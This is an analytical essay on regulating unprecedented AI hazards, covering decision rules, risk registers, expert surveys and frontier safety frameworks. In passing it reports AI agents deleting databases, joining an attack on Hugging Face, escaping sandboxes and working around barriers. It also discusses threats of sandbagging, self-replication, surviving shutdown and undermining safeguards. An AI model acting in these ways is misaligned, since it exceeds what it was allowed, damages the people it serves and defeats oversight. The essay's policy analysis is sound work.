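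Steel answers the dilemma with proportionality. A version of his principle specifies what kind of harm counts, how strong the evidence must be, and which precaution follows. Regulators may use a version only if it doesn't also rule out the precaution it requires, and they must prefer cheaper precautions. If limits on agents also slowed the repair of security flaws, and so made a $100 billion cyberattack just as plausible, the version that required the limits would also rule them out. The regulator would then have to find a different precaution, such as backups alone.

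In a review of *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, Manson objects that Steel never makes clear what a catastrophe is. Steel thinks a carbon tax costing 1% to 3.5% of the world's output would not be an economic catastrophe. The example hazard would cost less than 0.1% of world output, so it might not count as a catastrophe by that standard, even though it could bankrupt thousands of companies.

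Manson also worries about counting the same harm several times, because Steel wants caution in the science, in the choice of decision rule and in the rule itself. Suppose the chance of harm is really 0.3%. A cautious scientist doubles it to 0.6%, and a cautious regulator then counts each dollar of damage twice. A protective measure now looks as worthwhile as it would if the chance were 1.2%, and it passes, although neither of them meant to exaggerate fourfold. Steel would reply that scientists can't avoid value judgements when they decide how much evidence is enough. But they can still report their best estimate separately and let the regulator add the caution once, openly.

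### Choosing what works across many models

Regulators can also look for an option that does acceptably well whichever estimate is right. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes at the research organisation RAND developed this approach, known as robust decision making, in the early 2000s. Analysts run each option through hundreds or thousands of models with different assumptions, look for the conditions under which it fails, and try to improve it.

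Suppose a cheaper measure covers only the companies where agents could do the most damage. It costs $20 million a year and cuts the chance of disaster by a fifth. The regulator can choose either measure but not both.

| Annual chance | Net result of the $500 million measure | Net result of the $20 million measure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | −$495 million | −$18 million |
| 0.1% | −$450 million | 0 |
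| 1% | 0 | +$180 million |
| 5% | +$2 billion | +$980 million |

A regulator who wants to do reasonably well under most of the estimates will choose the cheaper measure, which is either the best option or within $18 million of it for three of the four. One who most fears a large mistake will follow minimax regret and choose the expensive measure, because the cheaper one falls about $1 billion short of the best option if the probability is 5%.

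Counting the models in which an option succeeds is risky, because the count depends on which models the analysts chose to run. Adding ten more models with low probabilities would make the expensive measure look worse without any new evidence. Counting this way implicitly treats every model as equally likely. Supporters of robust decision making reply that the count matters less than finding the assumption that would change the decision. In this case, the expensive measure is the better choice if the chance is above 1.6%. The regulator could start with the cheaper measure and agree in advance to switch if new evidence raises the estimate above that threshold.

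### When enormous losses dominate the calculation

So far the loss has been fixed at $100 billion. But a fault that could cause $100 billion in damage might also cause $1 trillion, and expected value can give strange results when the loss has no limit.

In the earlier example, 100 agent incidents a year each cost more than $1 million, and incidents become ten times rarer with each tenfold increase in cost. Incidents costing between $1 million and $10 million then add about $230 million a year to the expected loss, and so does each larger tenfold band. The total therefore grows without limit unless the assessor sets a maximum cost per incident. If incidents become only five times rarer at each step, each band adds twice as much as the one before, so the largest disasters, which nobody has observed, account for most of the total. If they become thirty times rarer, each band adds a third as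 much as the one before, and the total is finite.

In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman published a more general result about climate change that he called the dismal theorem. It assumes that people have too little data to know how widely outcomes can vary, which makes extreme outcomes more likely than a bell curve would suggest. It also assumes that the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as people get poorer. Under these assumptions, the expected benefit of saving one more dollar for the future is infinite.

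For example, suppose a dollar is worth 100 times as much to people whose income has fallen to a tenth of its present level, 10,000 times as much if it has fallen to a hundredth, and 1,000,000 times as much if it has fallen to a thousandth. If the chances of these outcomes are 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%, they add 1, 10 and 100 to the expected value of a saved dollar. If the pattern continues, each further outcome is a tenth as likely but makes a dollar worth 100 times as much, so the sum never stops growing.

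William Nordhaus, another economist who studied climate change, replied that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. If there is a maximum loss, or if probabilities fall quickly enough as losses grow, the answer is finite. Weitzman knew that a limit on the loss would remove the infinity, but he worried that the answer would then depend heavily on the limit, and nobody has good evidence for choosing one.

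The same difficulty arises for AI when someone adds extinction to the calculation. If each of 8 billion lives counts as $10 million, roughly what American regulators use, extinction would cost $80 quadrillion. A one in ten million chance of it each year would be an expected loss of $8 billion. If the measure halved that chance, it would be worth $4 billion a year, eight times its cost. That alone would justify the measure, whatever the regulator knows about the example hazard, even though nobody can check the probability behind it. Counting all future generations would make the benefit exceed the cost by far more.

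The philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrated this problem in a 2009 story called "Pascal's Mugging", a name the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had coined. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back a huge reward the next day. Pascal doesn't believe him. But however small a chance Pascal gives the promise, the mugger can offer a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good bet.

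One remedy is to cap how much any outcome can count. This stops the mugger, but near the cap, larger disasters count for hardly more than smaller ones. If the cap is close to the value of four billion lives, the deaths of another four billion people will barely affect the decision.

Another remedy is to ignore probabilities below some cutoff, such as one in a million. It's hard to say why one in 900,000 should matter and one in 1.1 million shouldn't. People can also get below the cutoff by dividing a risk into parts. If each of 20 model releases has a one in two million chance of causing a catastrophe, a regulator could ignore every release, although together they have a one in 100,000 chance. She can avoid this by applying the cutoff to all 20 releases together. Steel points out that the harms of the precaution may also pass the cutoff, in which case the cutoff doesn't settle whether to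 take the precaution.

A third possibility is to become more sceptical as the claimed stakes rise. The mugger can name a number a thousand times larger without offering any more evidence, so Pascal can reasonably assign a probability more than a thousand times smaller. This is a sensible response to the mugger, but it could lead people to dismiss a genuine warning because the danger is so large.

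The example hazard is still not a Pascal's mugging. Several of the advisers' estimates are higher than the probability of a house fire, which people insure against. Even the 1% chance of extinction that some forecasters give is not tiny. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor worry that, with billions of lives at stake, an estimate this unreliable would justify extreme policies such as stopping AI development.

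### Arguments from mere possibility

Many arguments about new technology include no probability. For example, someone says that AI could cause a certain disaster and concludes that we shouldn't build it. In *Great Uncertainty About Small Things* (2005), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson calls this a mere possibility argument. In the positive version, someone says that a technology could cure a disease and concludes that we must develop it.

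Hansson doesn't think such arguments are always wrong. If a visitor to an arms factory picks up a newly made pistol, points it at his own head and is about to pull the trigger for fun, it makes sense to warn him that it could be loaded, even if we have no reason to think it is. He loses nothing by putting it down. But anyone can invent an unlimited number of these arguments, since almost any action could start a conflict that ends in war. Hansson therefore proposes two tests.

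The test of alternative effects is whether the same technology could just as plausibly have an opposite effect that matters at least as much. For instance, insect-sized flying robots might be used in military attacks, but they might also gather intelligence that makes war less likely. If neither is more plausible, the possibility of attacks isn't a good argument against building the robots. That doesn't show that anyone should build them, unless the opposite effect matters more.

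The test of alternative causes is whether the harm is just as plausible without the technology. Hansson applies it to the claim that nanotechnology would widen the gap between rich and poor. Almost any useful new technology might do that, including whatever people would develop instead, so the possibility isn't a reason to avoid nanotechnology in particular.

The example hazard does fairly well on both tests. Agents have already deleted databases and joined an attack on Hugging Face. It is also possible that thousands of agents could prevent a $100 billion disaster by acting together without being told to, but nothing like that has happened. The test of alternative causes is harder to pass, because the CrowdStrike crash involved no AI agents, which shows that shared software can do great damage on its own. That weakens the case for restricting agents in particular and strengthens the case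 for backups, which help whether or not agents are involved. But some agents have worked around the barriers in their way, which ordinary software doesn't do.

The tests still depend on judging what is "not less plausible", and people will disagree about that. Hansson's later paper, *Coping with the unpredictable effects of future technologies* (2011), makes the tests part of a longer procedure. Assessors first look for possibilities that point in different directions and ask scientists to refute or sharpen them. After applying the two tests, they judge how serious the remaining arguments are by whether the effect would be new, would have no limits in space or time, or would disturb a complex system. Finally, they look for a course of action they could still defend afterwards, however things turned out. A regulator deciding on the measure would ask whether she could defend having rejected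 it after a $100 billion disaster, and whether she could defend having spent $10 billion on it after 20 years without one.

### The dispute over evidence in AI policy

Private companies may use whatever forecasts they like, but being able to defend a decision matters more when a government imposes it on other people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a state shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Officials who act on a forecast must be able to explain it to the public, which they can do only if the forecaster has explained it to them. The explanation matters most when a policy imposes large burdens that fall much more heavily on some people than on others. For example, a ban on releasing models that anyone can download would mainly burden the companies and researchers who rely on them.

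In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), the law professor Matthew Tokson replies that this principle would invalidate many existing laws. Governments have acted on climate change and pandemics without being able to calculate the risks precisely. He thinks experts' warnings about AI are enough to justify precaution now, though he accepts that regulation would be wrong if its costs were likely to exceed its benefits.

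Tokson says a majority of AI experts give at least a 10% chance of extinction or something similar. In the large survey of AI researchers published that year, the share who did so ranged from about 38% to 51%, depending on the wording of the question, so "majority" overstates the result. His argument about the principle is stronger, because reasonable people reject the beliefs behind many ordinary laws, and a government that waited for all of them to agree could do very little. A more workable principle is that more severe restrictions need stronger public reasons. Regulators could defend compulsory backups by pointing to the PocketOS deletion and to past outages, but they would need much stronger reasons to justify a ban on agents.

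*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that waiting for evidence can prevent people from getting it. The existing evidence is a biased sample, partly because companies publish what suits them. Microsoft, for example, never published a report explaining what went wrong when its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Harms that are easy to measure also get more study than subtle ones, and technology companies fund or employ much of the research community.

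A clean record can mislead. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded at the start of its tenth. Laplace's rule would have given about a 9% chance of failure after nine clean flights, so even the simplest formula didn't justify confidence. Engineers also had better evidence than the flight count, because they had found damaged seals on the rocket boosters after earlier flights. The mistake was to rely on the wrong evidence, which is a reason to define evidence broadly rather than do without it.

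Casper and colleagues compare some calls for more evidence about AI with those the tobacco industry made. In 1965, a doctor told Congress that it should take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". The comparison shows how an industry can misuse uncertainty, but it doesn't show that a particular doubt about AI is dishonest or wrong, because companies can exploit reasonable doubts too.

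The most useful distinction in "Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" is between substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, and process rules, which govern how they do it. Banning a food ingredient is a substantive rule, while requiring a nutrition label is a process rule. Weak evidence can be a good reason to delay a ban, but it is a reason to introduce labels sooner. The paper lists 15 process measures, including registration of the most capable models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By its count in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine of them, and Britain and the United States one each.

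California has since moved in this direction. In 2024 its governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, which would have imposed safety requirements on developers of the most capable models, and said policy must rest on empirical evidence. In 2025 he signed SB 53, which relies mainly on published safety policies, incident reports and whistleblower protection.

Critics say such requirements are a burden and could lead to heavier rules later. Casper and colleagues answer that leading developers have already promised to do much of this, and that any heavier rules would come from lawmakers who had seen the evidence. The point about lawmakers is persuasive, but the point about existing promises is weaker for small companies, which have made no such promises and have fewer people to write reports.

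The two sides disagree less than their argument suggests. Casper and colleagues' main example of the evidence-based camp is a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and sixteen others, which says that highly committal policies need strong evidence. Casper and colleagues criticise the article for vague goals and for not disclosing five authors' industry ties. By mid-2025, Bommasani and many of the same researchers were disclosing such ties and making more specific proposals. They wanted governments to encourage testing before release, require companies to tell the public more about their safety practices, track harms after release and protect outside researchers from legal threats. They also acknowledged that tobacco and oil companies had used demands for evidence to delay action. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how much evidence substantive rules should need.

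In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) now call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they don't conclude that governments should slow it down. Since they expect very capable models to be widely available, they want many kinds of defence. They think society has neglected resilience the most, which is its ability to withstand and recover from harm. They also plan to test regularly whether AI can do open-ended AI research, for an early warning if it starts improving itself.

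Resilience has a practical advantage when people dispute a probability, because measures such as backups also help against hackers, fires and ordinary mistakes. If the $500 million measure saves companies $400 million a year on these problems, its net cost is $100 million and the break-even chance of the example hazard falls from 1% to 0.2%. If it saves $600 million, it is worth having even if the hazard's probability is zero. But resilience works only for harms that leave someone able to recover, so it can't replace prevention when the threat is extinction.

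### Acting before the dispute ends

Regulators can estimate the value of better evidence before paying for it. Suppose the regulator thinks there is a 20% chance that the example hazard's annual probability is 5%, and an 80% chance that it is 0.01%. Adopting the measure would then gain $4 million a year on average, so she is almost indifferent. If she knew which estimate was right, she would adopt the measure only in the 5% case, where it saves $2 billion, for an average gain of $400 million. Perfect information would therefore be worth $396 million for each year it guides the decision.

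Even an imperfect test can be valuable. She might run agents in thousands of simulated companies, introduce a shared fault, and see how far the damage spreads. If the result points to the right estimate 80% of the time, the test is worth about $237 million a year, far more than most safety tests cost.

Information has this kind of value only if it could change the decision. A study that showed whether the chance was 0.01% or 0.1% would not help decide on this measure, because the right decision is to reject it in both cases. Regulators can use this test to choose among research projects, since a study of the values around 1% matters more than a more precise estimate of a number far below it.

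Sunstein notes that the American government's guidance on regulation allowed agencies to postpone a decision while they gathered data, but warned that delay has costs. If the chance is really 5%, each year without the measure costs $2 billion on average. The regulator can often avoid this loss by adopting a temporary measure while the research continues.

Temporary measures are attractive because regulators can undo them. If a measure costs $500 million a year and a regulator cancels it after one year because she learns that the chance of disaster is only 0.01%, the net loss is about $495 million. If companies had instead spent $5 billion at the start on equipment with no other use, nearly all of that money would have been wasted. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that an irreversible choice has a hidden drawback, because it prevents people from acting on what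 they learn later.

The difficulty of reversing a choice can count for or against caution. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download can't take it back, and a company that dismisses the staff who used to do its agents' work may not be able to switch the agents off. But a temporary ban can become permanent if it drives an industry abroad. Regulators also need to ask how long each choice would take to reverse. Manson reads Steel as counting damage as irreversible if recovery takes a long time, and asks how long is too long.

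People who disagree about the probability can sometimes agree on a conditional plan. In this case, they could adopt the $20 million measure now, require companies to report incidents, and switch to the $500 million measure if the estimated chance rises above 1.6%. The adviser who says 0.01% should accept this easily, because he expects the switch never to happen. The adviser who says 5% gets some protection immediately and expects the evidence to support his estimate. He still has a reason to object, since the plan assumes that warning signs will appear before the disaster, and a fault shared by thousands of companies might give none. The plan could partly address this objection by having companies prepare the larger measure in advance, so that they could introduce it within days.

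## How AI risk registers rank hazards that have not occurred

Before a regulator can compare safety measures for a hazard, somebody has to decide which hazards deserve attention. This is usually done with a risk register, an organised list of hazards that is often ranked by likelihood and impact. People compile AI risk registers from reports of things that have gone wrong and published concerns about things that might. The example hazard, in which many agents built on one model cause $100 billion in damage at once, can enter a register only as a published concern because it has not happened.

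### Incident databases

The AI Incident Database has collected news reports of harm and near-harm involving AI since 2020. Anyone can submit a report, and editors decide whether it describes a new incident or one already in the database. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that uses software to scan news from around the world, group articles about the same event and sort the events by type of harm. The monitor also records what the OECD calls hazards, events that could plausibly have led to harm, but only after a news outlet has reported them.

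Both collections therefore depend on what journalists hear about and find interesting. A deepfake of a politician makes headlines, but a company whose AI agent corrupts the company's accounts has every reason to keep quiet. Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 new incidents in the AI Incident Database in 2024, 56% more than the year before. That is far fewer than the tens of thousands of episodes that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating, though most of those did no known harm. The 56% rise is hard to interpret because it could come from more harm, more use of AI or more press interest.

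### The MIT AI Risk Repository

Researchers at MIT built the AI Risk Repository by collecting risks from published frameworks that classify AI risks and sorting them into categories. A risk mentioned in one of these frameworks can be included even if it has never caused an incident. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) report a total of 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks, in seven domains and 24 categories.

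That allows unprecedented hazards to be included, but the number of entries in a category measures how often people write about a risk, which is weak evidence of how likely it is. People who write frameworks read each other's work, so ten entries about the same danger may all go back to one influential paper. The counts also depend on which topics are in fashion. In the first version, from 2024, roughly three in five frameworks mentioned unfair discrimination and about one in eight mentioned competition between developers. That version had no category for multi-agent risks, one of the closest matches for the example hazard. The researchers added it later, as more people began to write about agents.

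Ziosi and colleagues find that most organisations still don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems, even though the number of published risk taxonomies keeps growing.

### Where the two sources disagree

MIT's AI Incident Tracker offers the most direct comparison. It uses a language model to sort entries from the AI Incident Database into the repository's categories and rate the severity of each harm. It shows many incidents of fraud, deepfakes, discrimination and unreliable systems, but few or none involving multi-agent risks, competition between developers or the welfare of AI systems, which the repository also lists. Small differences between categories mean little, because the tracker inherits the database's reporting bias and a language model that reads only news reports can easily misjudge a cause.

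Some of the empty categories could never contain an incident because they describe conditions, not events. Competition between developers, for example, is a pressure that makes other accidents more likely. Other harms may happen without anyone reporting them. But nobody could overlook the $100 billion in damage from the example hazard, so its absence from the databases is very good evidence that it hasn't happened yet.

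### Scoring likelihood and impact

The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), the current public version of an internal assessment, shows how ranking works in practice. Published on 14 July, it lists 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios, from floods to attacks on satellites.

Officials first write a reasonable worst-case scenario for each risk. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines this as the worst plausible version of the risk, leaving out highly unlikely extremes. The department responsible for the risk then estimates its likelihood and impact, and panels of experts from inside and outside government challenge these estimates.

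Each risk falls into one of five likelihood bands: below 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and above 25%. The percentages cover the next five years for accidents and natural disasters, but only two years for deliberate attacks, because attack threats change faster. Impact is scored from 1 (minor) to 5 (catastrophic), based on the most severe consequences across seven areas, including human welfare, essential services and the economy. The two scores give each risk a position on a grid.

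This method can rate some hazards that have never occurred. The register includes "disease X", a pandemic caused by a pathogen that nobody has identified yet, and gives it a catastrophic impact and a likelihood of 5–25%. Past pandemics provide a base rate even though the pathogen is unknown. The world has had five influenza or coronavirus pandemics since 1918, which suggests about a 20% chance of another within five years. Counting only the two deadliest, in 1918 and 2020, gives about 9%. Both figures fall in the 5–25% band, so either reference class leads to the same likelihood rating.

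### When the likelihood box has no data

For the example hazard it matters a great deal. On the British scale, the four advisers in the earlier example would choose four different scores:

| Annual chance | Over five years | Score as an accident | Over two years | Score as an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.05% | 1 | 0.02% | 1 |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2 | just under 0.2% | 1 |
| 1% | 4.9% | 3 | 2% | 3 |
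| 5% | 23% | 4 | 10% | 4 |

The second adviser's score also depends on whether officials classify disobedience by AI agents as an accident or an attack, and that classification is unrelated to how often the agents would cause a disaster.

Four years in which a hazard has not occurred are too few to show which likelihood score is right. An assessor would need more than 50 such years to rule out even the highest band, and about 7,500 to show that the likelihood belongs in the lowest.

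Because the hazard has never occurred, the assessor has to get a number from a risk model or from experts, and recording that number can mislead later readers. Suppose she thinks 0.01% a year is slightly more plausible than the other estimates and enters a 1. An engineer might give the same score to a well-understood failure after thousands of years of safe operation. Readers of the grid can't tell whether a 1 reflects good reason to think the hazard is rare or only a best guess.

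The lowest band has no minimum probability, which makes this worse. Hazards with annual chances of one in 3,000 and one in three billion both score 1. If each would cause $100 billion in damage, the first has an expected loss of about $33 million a year and the second about $33.

Some registers multiply the likelihood and impact scores to rank the risks. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed in 2008 that this kind of scoring can rank a smaller risk above a larger one. Suppose each impact level stands for ten times as much damage as the one below, with $100 billion at level 5. A level 5 hazard with a 0.1% chance scores 1 × 5 = 5, and its expected loss is $100 million. A level 2 hazard causes $100 million in damage, and with a 3% chance it scores 3 × 2 = 6, although its expected loss is only $3 million. This system most often ranks rare catastrophes too low, and unprecedented hazards tend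 to be among them.

The choice of scenario can also change the score. Officials have to exclude "highly unlikely" extremes before they estimate a scenario's likelihood, so for an unprecedented hazard they need a rough estimate of that likelihood before they start. For example, they might reject a $100 billion scenario as too extreme and write a $1 billion version instead. If incidents become ten times rarer with each tenfold increase in cost, the new scenario is 100 times more likely. An annual chance of 0.1% would become 10%, raising the likelihood score from 2 to 5, while the impact score would fall.

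Older government guidance, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), told departments to base each scenario on background information such as intelligence reports, accurate datasets or historical precedent. This is a sensible way to exclude far-fetched scenarios, but it favours hazards that resemble past ones. Before Covid-19, for example, British planners had concentrated on influenza.

A better entry would give the full range of scores that informed people defend and note the evidence behind it. For the example hazard, "1 to 4, from expert judgement" would show readers that better information could change the ranking. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience*, which reviews the British method, recommends using scenarios to explore uncertainty. Officials could do this by scoring a $1 billion and a $100 billion version of the hazard side by side.

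### AI in the 2026 edition

AI first appeared in the British register in 2023, as Tech Monitor reported, but it still has no position of its own on the grid. The government separates acute risks, which are discrete events that need an emergency response, from chronic risks, which gradually erode the economy, security or way of life. It classes AI, climate change and antimicrobial resistance as chronic, and assesses them in a separate document by a different method.

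In February 2026 the government was asked in Parliament whether the next edition would include scenarios where people lose control of AI. Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied for the government that all risks were under review and that the 2025 edition already referred to AI as a chronic risk. The July edition added seven risks, according to Defence Online (2026), none of which is a loss of control of AI. They are interference in democracy, a cyberattack on the water system, disruption of the criminal justice system, accidental damage to the gas network, two threats to data infrastructure, and "digital resilience failure".

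The last of these is the most similar to the example hazard. The UK government based it on the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 and gives it a significant impact and a likelihood of 5–25%. Several other changes follow real events, including reported cyberattacks on water companies and the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal. Learning from events is right, but it means that a shared software fault entered the register after it had crashed computers around the world, while a shared fault in AI agents is still missing because it has not yet caused a disaster.

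A reasonable defence of this approach is that the government prepares for consequences that many risks share. A hospital without computers needs much the same help whether a bad update or a disobedient agent caused the failure. Officials must also explain how chronic risks such as AI make each acute risk worse. For instance, they say that AI makes cyberattacks faster and lets less skilled people carry them out.

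A mass failure of AI agents would be an acute event, since it could start and finish in an afternoon. It might also need a different response from a bad software update. Engineers can start repairing machines immediately after a bad update, but after a mass failure of agents they would first have to find and stop the agents. A plan for digital failure would be incomplete without this step. It is also unclear who would write the plan. Each risk in the register belongs to a department or another government body, and none is obviously responsible for a fault spread across thousands of companies in every sector.

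### The 2026 Delphi study

Saeri and colleagues tried to estimate a likelihood for each of the repository's 24 categories. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. The experts judged severity only for categories in which they claimed expertise, so each estimate comes from between 34 and 163 people.

The experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely each level was by 2030. Catastrophic meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or an equally grave harm of another kind, such as the worldwide collapse of democracy. They did this once for "business as usual", with no new safety measures for AI, and once for a future in which governments and companies make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts. These are the average chances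 of catastrophe for the five categories with the highest severity, along with misalignment, in which AI systems pursue goals that conflict with human ones:

| Category | Business as usual | With pragmatic measures | What is on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | Sandbox escapes, the attack on Hugging Face |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% | Criminals and states using AI to hack |
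| Power centralisation | 18% | 11% | A trend rather than incidents |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% | Agents disobeying instructions |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | A pressure rather than incidents |
| False information | 12.8% | 5–10% | Many incidents |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 categories had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. Even with pragmatic measures, all 24 stayed above 5%. If this ranking is roughly right, counting incidents would place several of the gravest AI risks near the bottom.

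The ranking is more useful than the percentages, which are probably too high. The panel included many people who work on AI risk and few with a record of accurate forecasting, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried. The format may also have raised the numbers, because an expert who puts five points in every box she considers unlikely gives each risk a 5% chance of catastrophe. One panellist was more than 99.999% sure that the risk to AI welfare would come to nothing, yet the panel's average chance of catastrophe was above 5% for every category. A minority with very high estimates can produce an average like that.

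Combining the categories would also be wrong. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against this reading because the risks are probably correlated and nobody asked the panel about them jointly. The categories also overlap, since a weapon designed with AI could count as a dangerous capability or as a weapon.

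The definition of catastrophe adds another difficulty. The researchers first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after six experts tested the survey, partly because some harms already cost more than that every year. The question on MIT FutureTech's results page is how likely each level of harm is "over the next 5 years", with no requirement that the harm come from one event. One expert could therefore reach $100 billion by adding up five years of ordinary AI-assisted crime, while another might picture a single, unprecedented attack of that size, and their answers would be averaged together.

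The experts disagreed most about how many points to give to catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues single out this disagreement for misalignment, dangerous capabilities, power centralisation and AI welfare, which have no historical base rates. The experts agreed more about risks such as cybercrime, which have a historical record. When all the experts could choose their three greatest concerns from the full list, overreliance on AI ranked eighth, although it ranked 20th by severity. Familiar problems may come to mind more easily, or the experts may care about something that the severity scale misses.

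### Sorting risks by the kind of evidence

Assessors can also avoid hiding ignorance inside a low score by giving no score. The *International AI Safety Report*, a review of research on general-purpose AI supported by more than 30 countries, mostly takes this approach. Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks* (2026) lists deepfakes, biological weapons and cyberattacks among the growing concerns in the second edition. The kind of evidence available differs among the three.

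For deepfakes, the report cites real victims of fraud and sexual abuse. For cyberattacks, it cites both real cases and tests of what models can do. The evidence on biological weapons comes mostly from tests. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because they couldn't rule out that the models would help a novice make such a weapon. According to the report, experiments have shown early signs of loss of control, but the AI systems of the time lacked the abilities needed for it, and experts disagree widely about how likely it is.

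This shows how much of each path to harm people have observed, which a single score does not. The categories also have to change quickly. The second edition appeared in February 2026, five months before hundreds of agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, so some behaviour it documented mainly from experiments has since occurred outside them.

However, sorting risks by evidence doesn't settle which one a government should address first. A minister who can fund only one programme still has to compare a certain, moderate harm with an uncertain, enormous one. Labels such as "established" and "emerging" may lead her to favour the established risk without noticing, because an emerging risk sounds like one that can wait.

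### Entering the example hazard

The existing registers would give the example hazard very different weights:

| Source | Where it would go | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Incident databases | Nowhere, though they can record PocketOS and Hugging Face | None until it happens |
| MIT AI Risk Repository | Multi-agent risks or misalignment | One entry among 1,725, with no probability |
| UK register | Nowhere, with digital resilience failure the nearest entry | No score |
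| Delphi study | Misalignment, dangerous capabilities or multi-agent risks | No estimate of its own, only the category's |

None of the Delphi percentages is an estimate for the example hazard, which would be only a small part of any category. The hazard is also hard to place in a list that puts each risk in one category, because it combines disobedience, shared software and cascading failure. One of the Delphi experts called multi-agent systems "more a catalyst of other risks" than a risk in their own right.

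An assessor who wrote a separate entry on the British scale could start from the second adviser's estimate of a one in 1,000 chance per year. That is 0.5% over five years, which gives a likelihood score of 2, with a range from 1 to 4. Worldwide damage of $100 billion just reaches the Delphi study's catastrophic level, but the impact on Britain alone might be lower. Britain produces about 3% of the world's output, so its share would be around $3 billion, which officials might score as significant, the same level as a digital resilience failure.

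On a worldwide register, the hazard would then sit close to where the British government puts a national power outage, which it describes as unlikely but catastrophic. That seems a reasonable weight for now. It justifies a named owner, a rehearsed plan for shutting down agents and some research into how far a shared fault would spread, but not ranking the hazard above disease X. The entry should also record which of the hazard's five steps people have observed. If tests showed that the damage could spread to thousands of companies, and the central estimate rose to 1% a year, the likelihood score would go up from 2 to 3 before any such disaster had happened.

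## How frontier safety frameworks choose which threats to prepare for

A risk register needs a likelihood for each hazard, but for a hazard that has never occurred, that number is mostly judgement. The companies that build the most capable AI models avoid this problem by asking what a model could do, not how often harm has occurred. They publish the answers in frontier safety frameworks, which are their policies for identifying severe risks and deciding what safeguards those risks require. Companies can therefore change how they train and release models in response to a hazard that has not yet harmed anyone.

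AI companies usually describe how AI could contribute to a disaster, work out which abilities a model would need, and set a capability threshold at that level. They then test new models and add safeguards if one reaches the threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains in a footnote that experience with earlier models is good evidence about existing risks, but that new kinds of severe harm may need significant safeguards even though they have never happened.

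Developers can know that a model could help a novice make a nerve agent without knowing how many novices would try. The choice of hazards is very important because no test result can trigger safeguards against a hazard that has no threshold.

### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI gives its closest attention to what it calls Tracked Categories. A capability belongs there only if the risk it creates is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable.

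A risk is plausible if someone can trace a causal path from frontier AI to severe harm. This is a low bar, since no step on the path needs to have happened and nobody has to estimate its probability. The example hazard, in which many agents built on one model cause $100 billion in damage at once, easily meets it. Many of the mere possibility arguments that Hansson criticised would also meet it, because a skilled writer can describe a causal path to almost any outcome. Risks therefore have to be ruled out mainly by the other criteria.

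OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. In 2025 it stopped tracking persuasion, partly because it didn't think the risks fitted this definition. It now deals with political manipulation through its rules for users and its investigations of misuse.

A risk is net new if people couldn't cause the same outcome without frontier AI, using the tools available in about 2021. Unlike incident databases, which favour familiar hazards, this criterion favours unprecedented ones. It can also include a familiar kind of harm that becomes larger, cheaper to cause or possible for a new kind of attacker. For example, the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack did about $10 billion in damage by a White House estimate, so an attack ten times larger could still count as net new.

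The last criterion is that people feel the harm immediately or have no feasible way to repair it. That leaves out gradual harms, such as a society losing the skills it has handed over to AI. The British government made almost the opposite choice when it classed AI as a chronic risk and left it out of the risk matrix for sudden emergencies.

OpenAI drew partly on an earlier Meta framework for this list. The second edition of that framework, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, has four very similar criteria but no separate one for measurability.

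### What "measurable" keeps out

OpenAI counts a risk as measurable if it can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for harm. A hazard can fail this criterion because testing methods are immature, even if the hazard is large.

Hazards that could be severe but don't meet all five criteria can become Research Categories. OpenAI lists five: models acting for long periods without human direction, deliberately underperforming in tests (sandbagging), surviving and copying themselves, undermining safeguards, and helping to create nuclear or radiological threats. The nuclear case shows that a severe risk can be hard to measure. Few harms would be worse than a nuclear explosion, but OpenAI can't fully study the risk on its own because much of the relevant information is classified.

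OpenAI treats its Tracked and Research Categories very differently. For each Tracked Category, it sets a High and a Critical threshold. It usually requires safeguards before releasing a model that reaches the High threshold, and it requires safeguards during development for a model that reaches the Critical threshold. For Research Categories, it promises to improve its threat models and tests and to share its findings where feasible.

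Research Categories do affect what OpenAI requires, but mostly through the Tracked Categories. If a model reaches the High or Critical threshold in biology, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement, OpenAI requires a report on safeguards against misalignment. A model that was unusually good at surviving shutdown but reached none of those thresholds would not trigger that report. OpenAI might then make replication a Tracked Category, but it would be setting the threshold after the ability had appeared.

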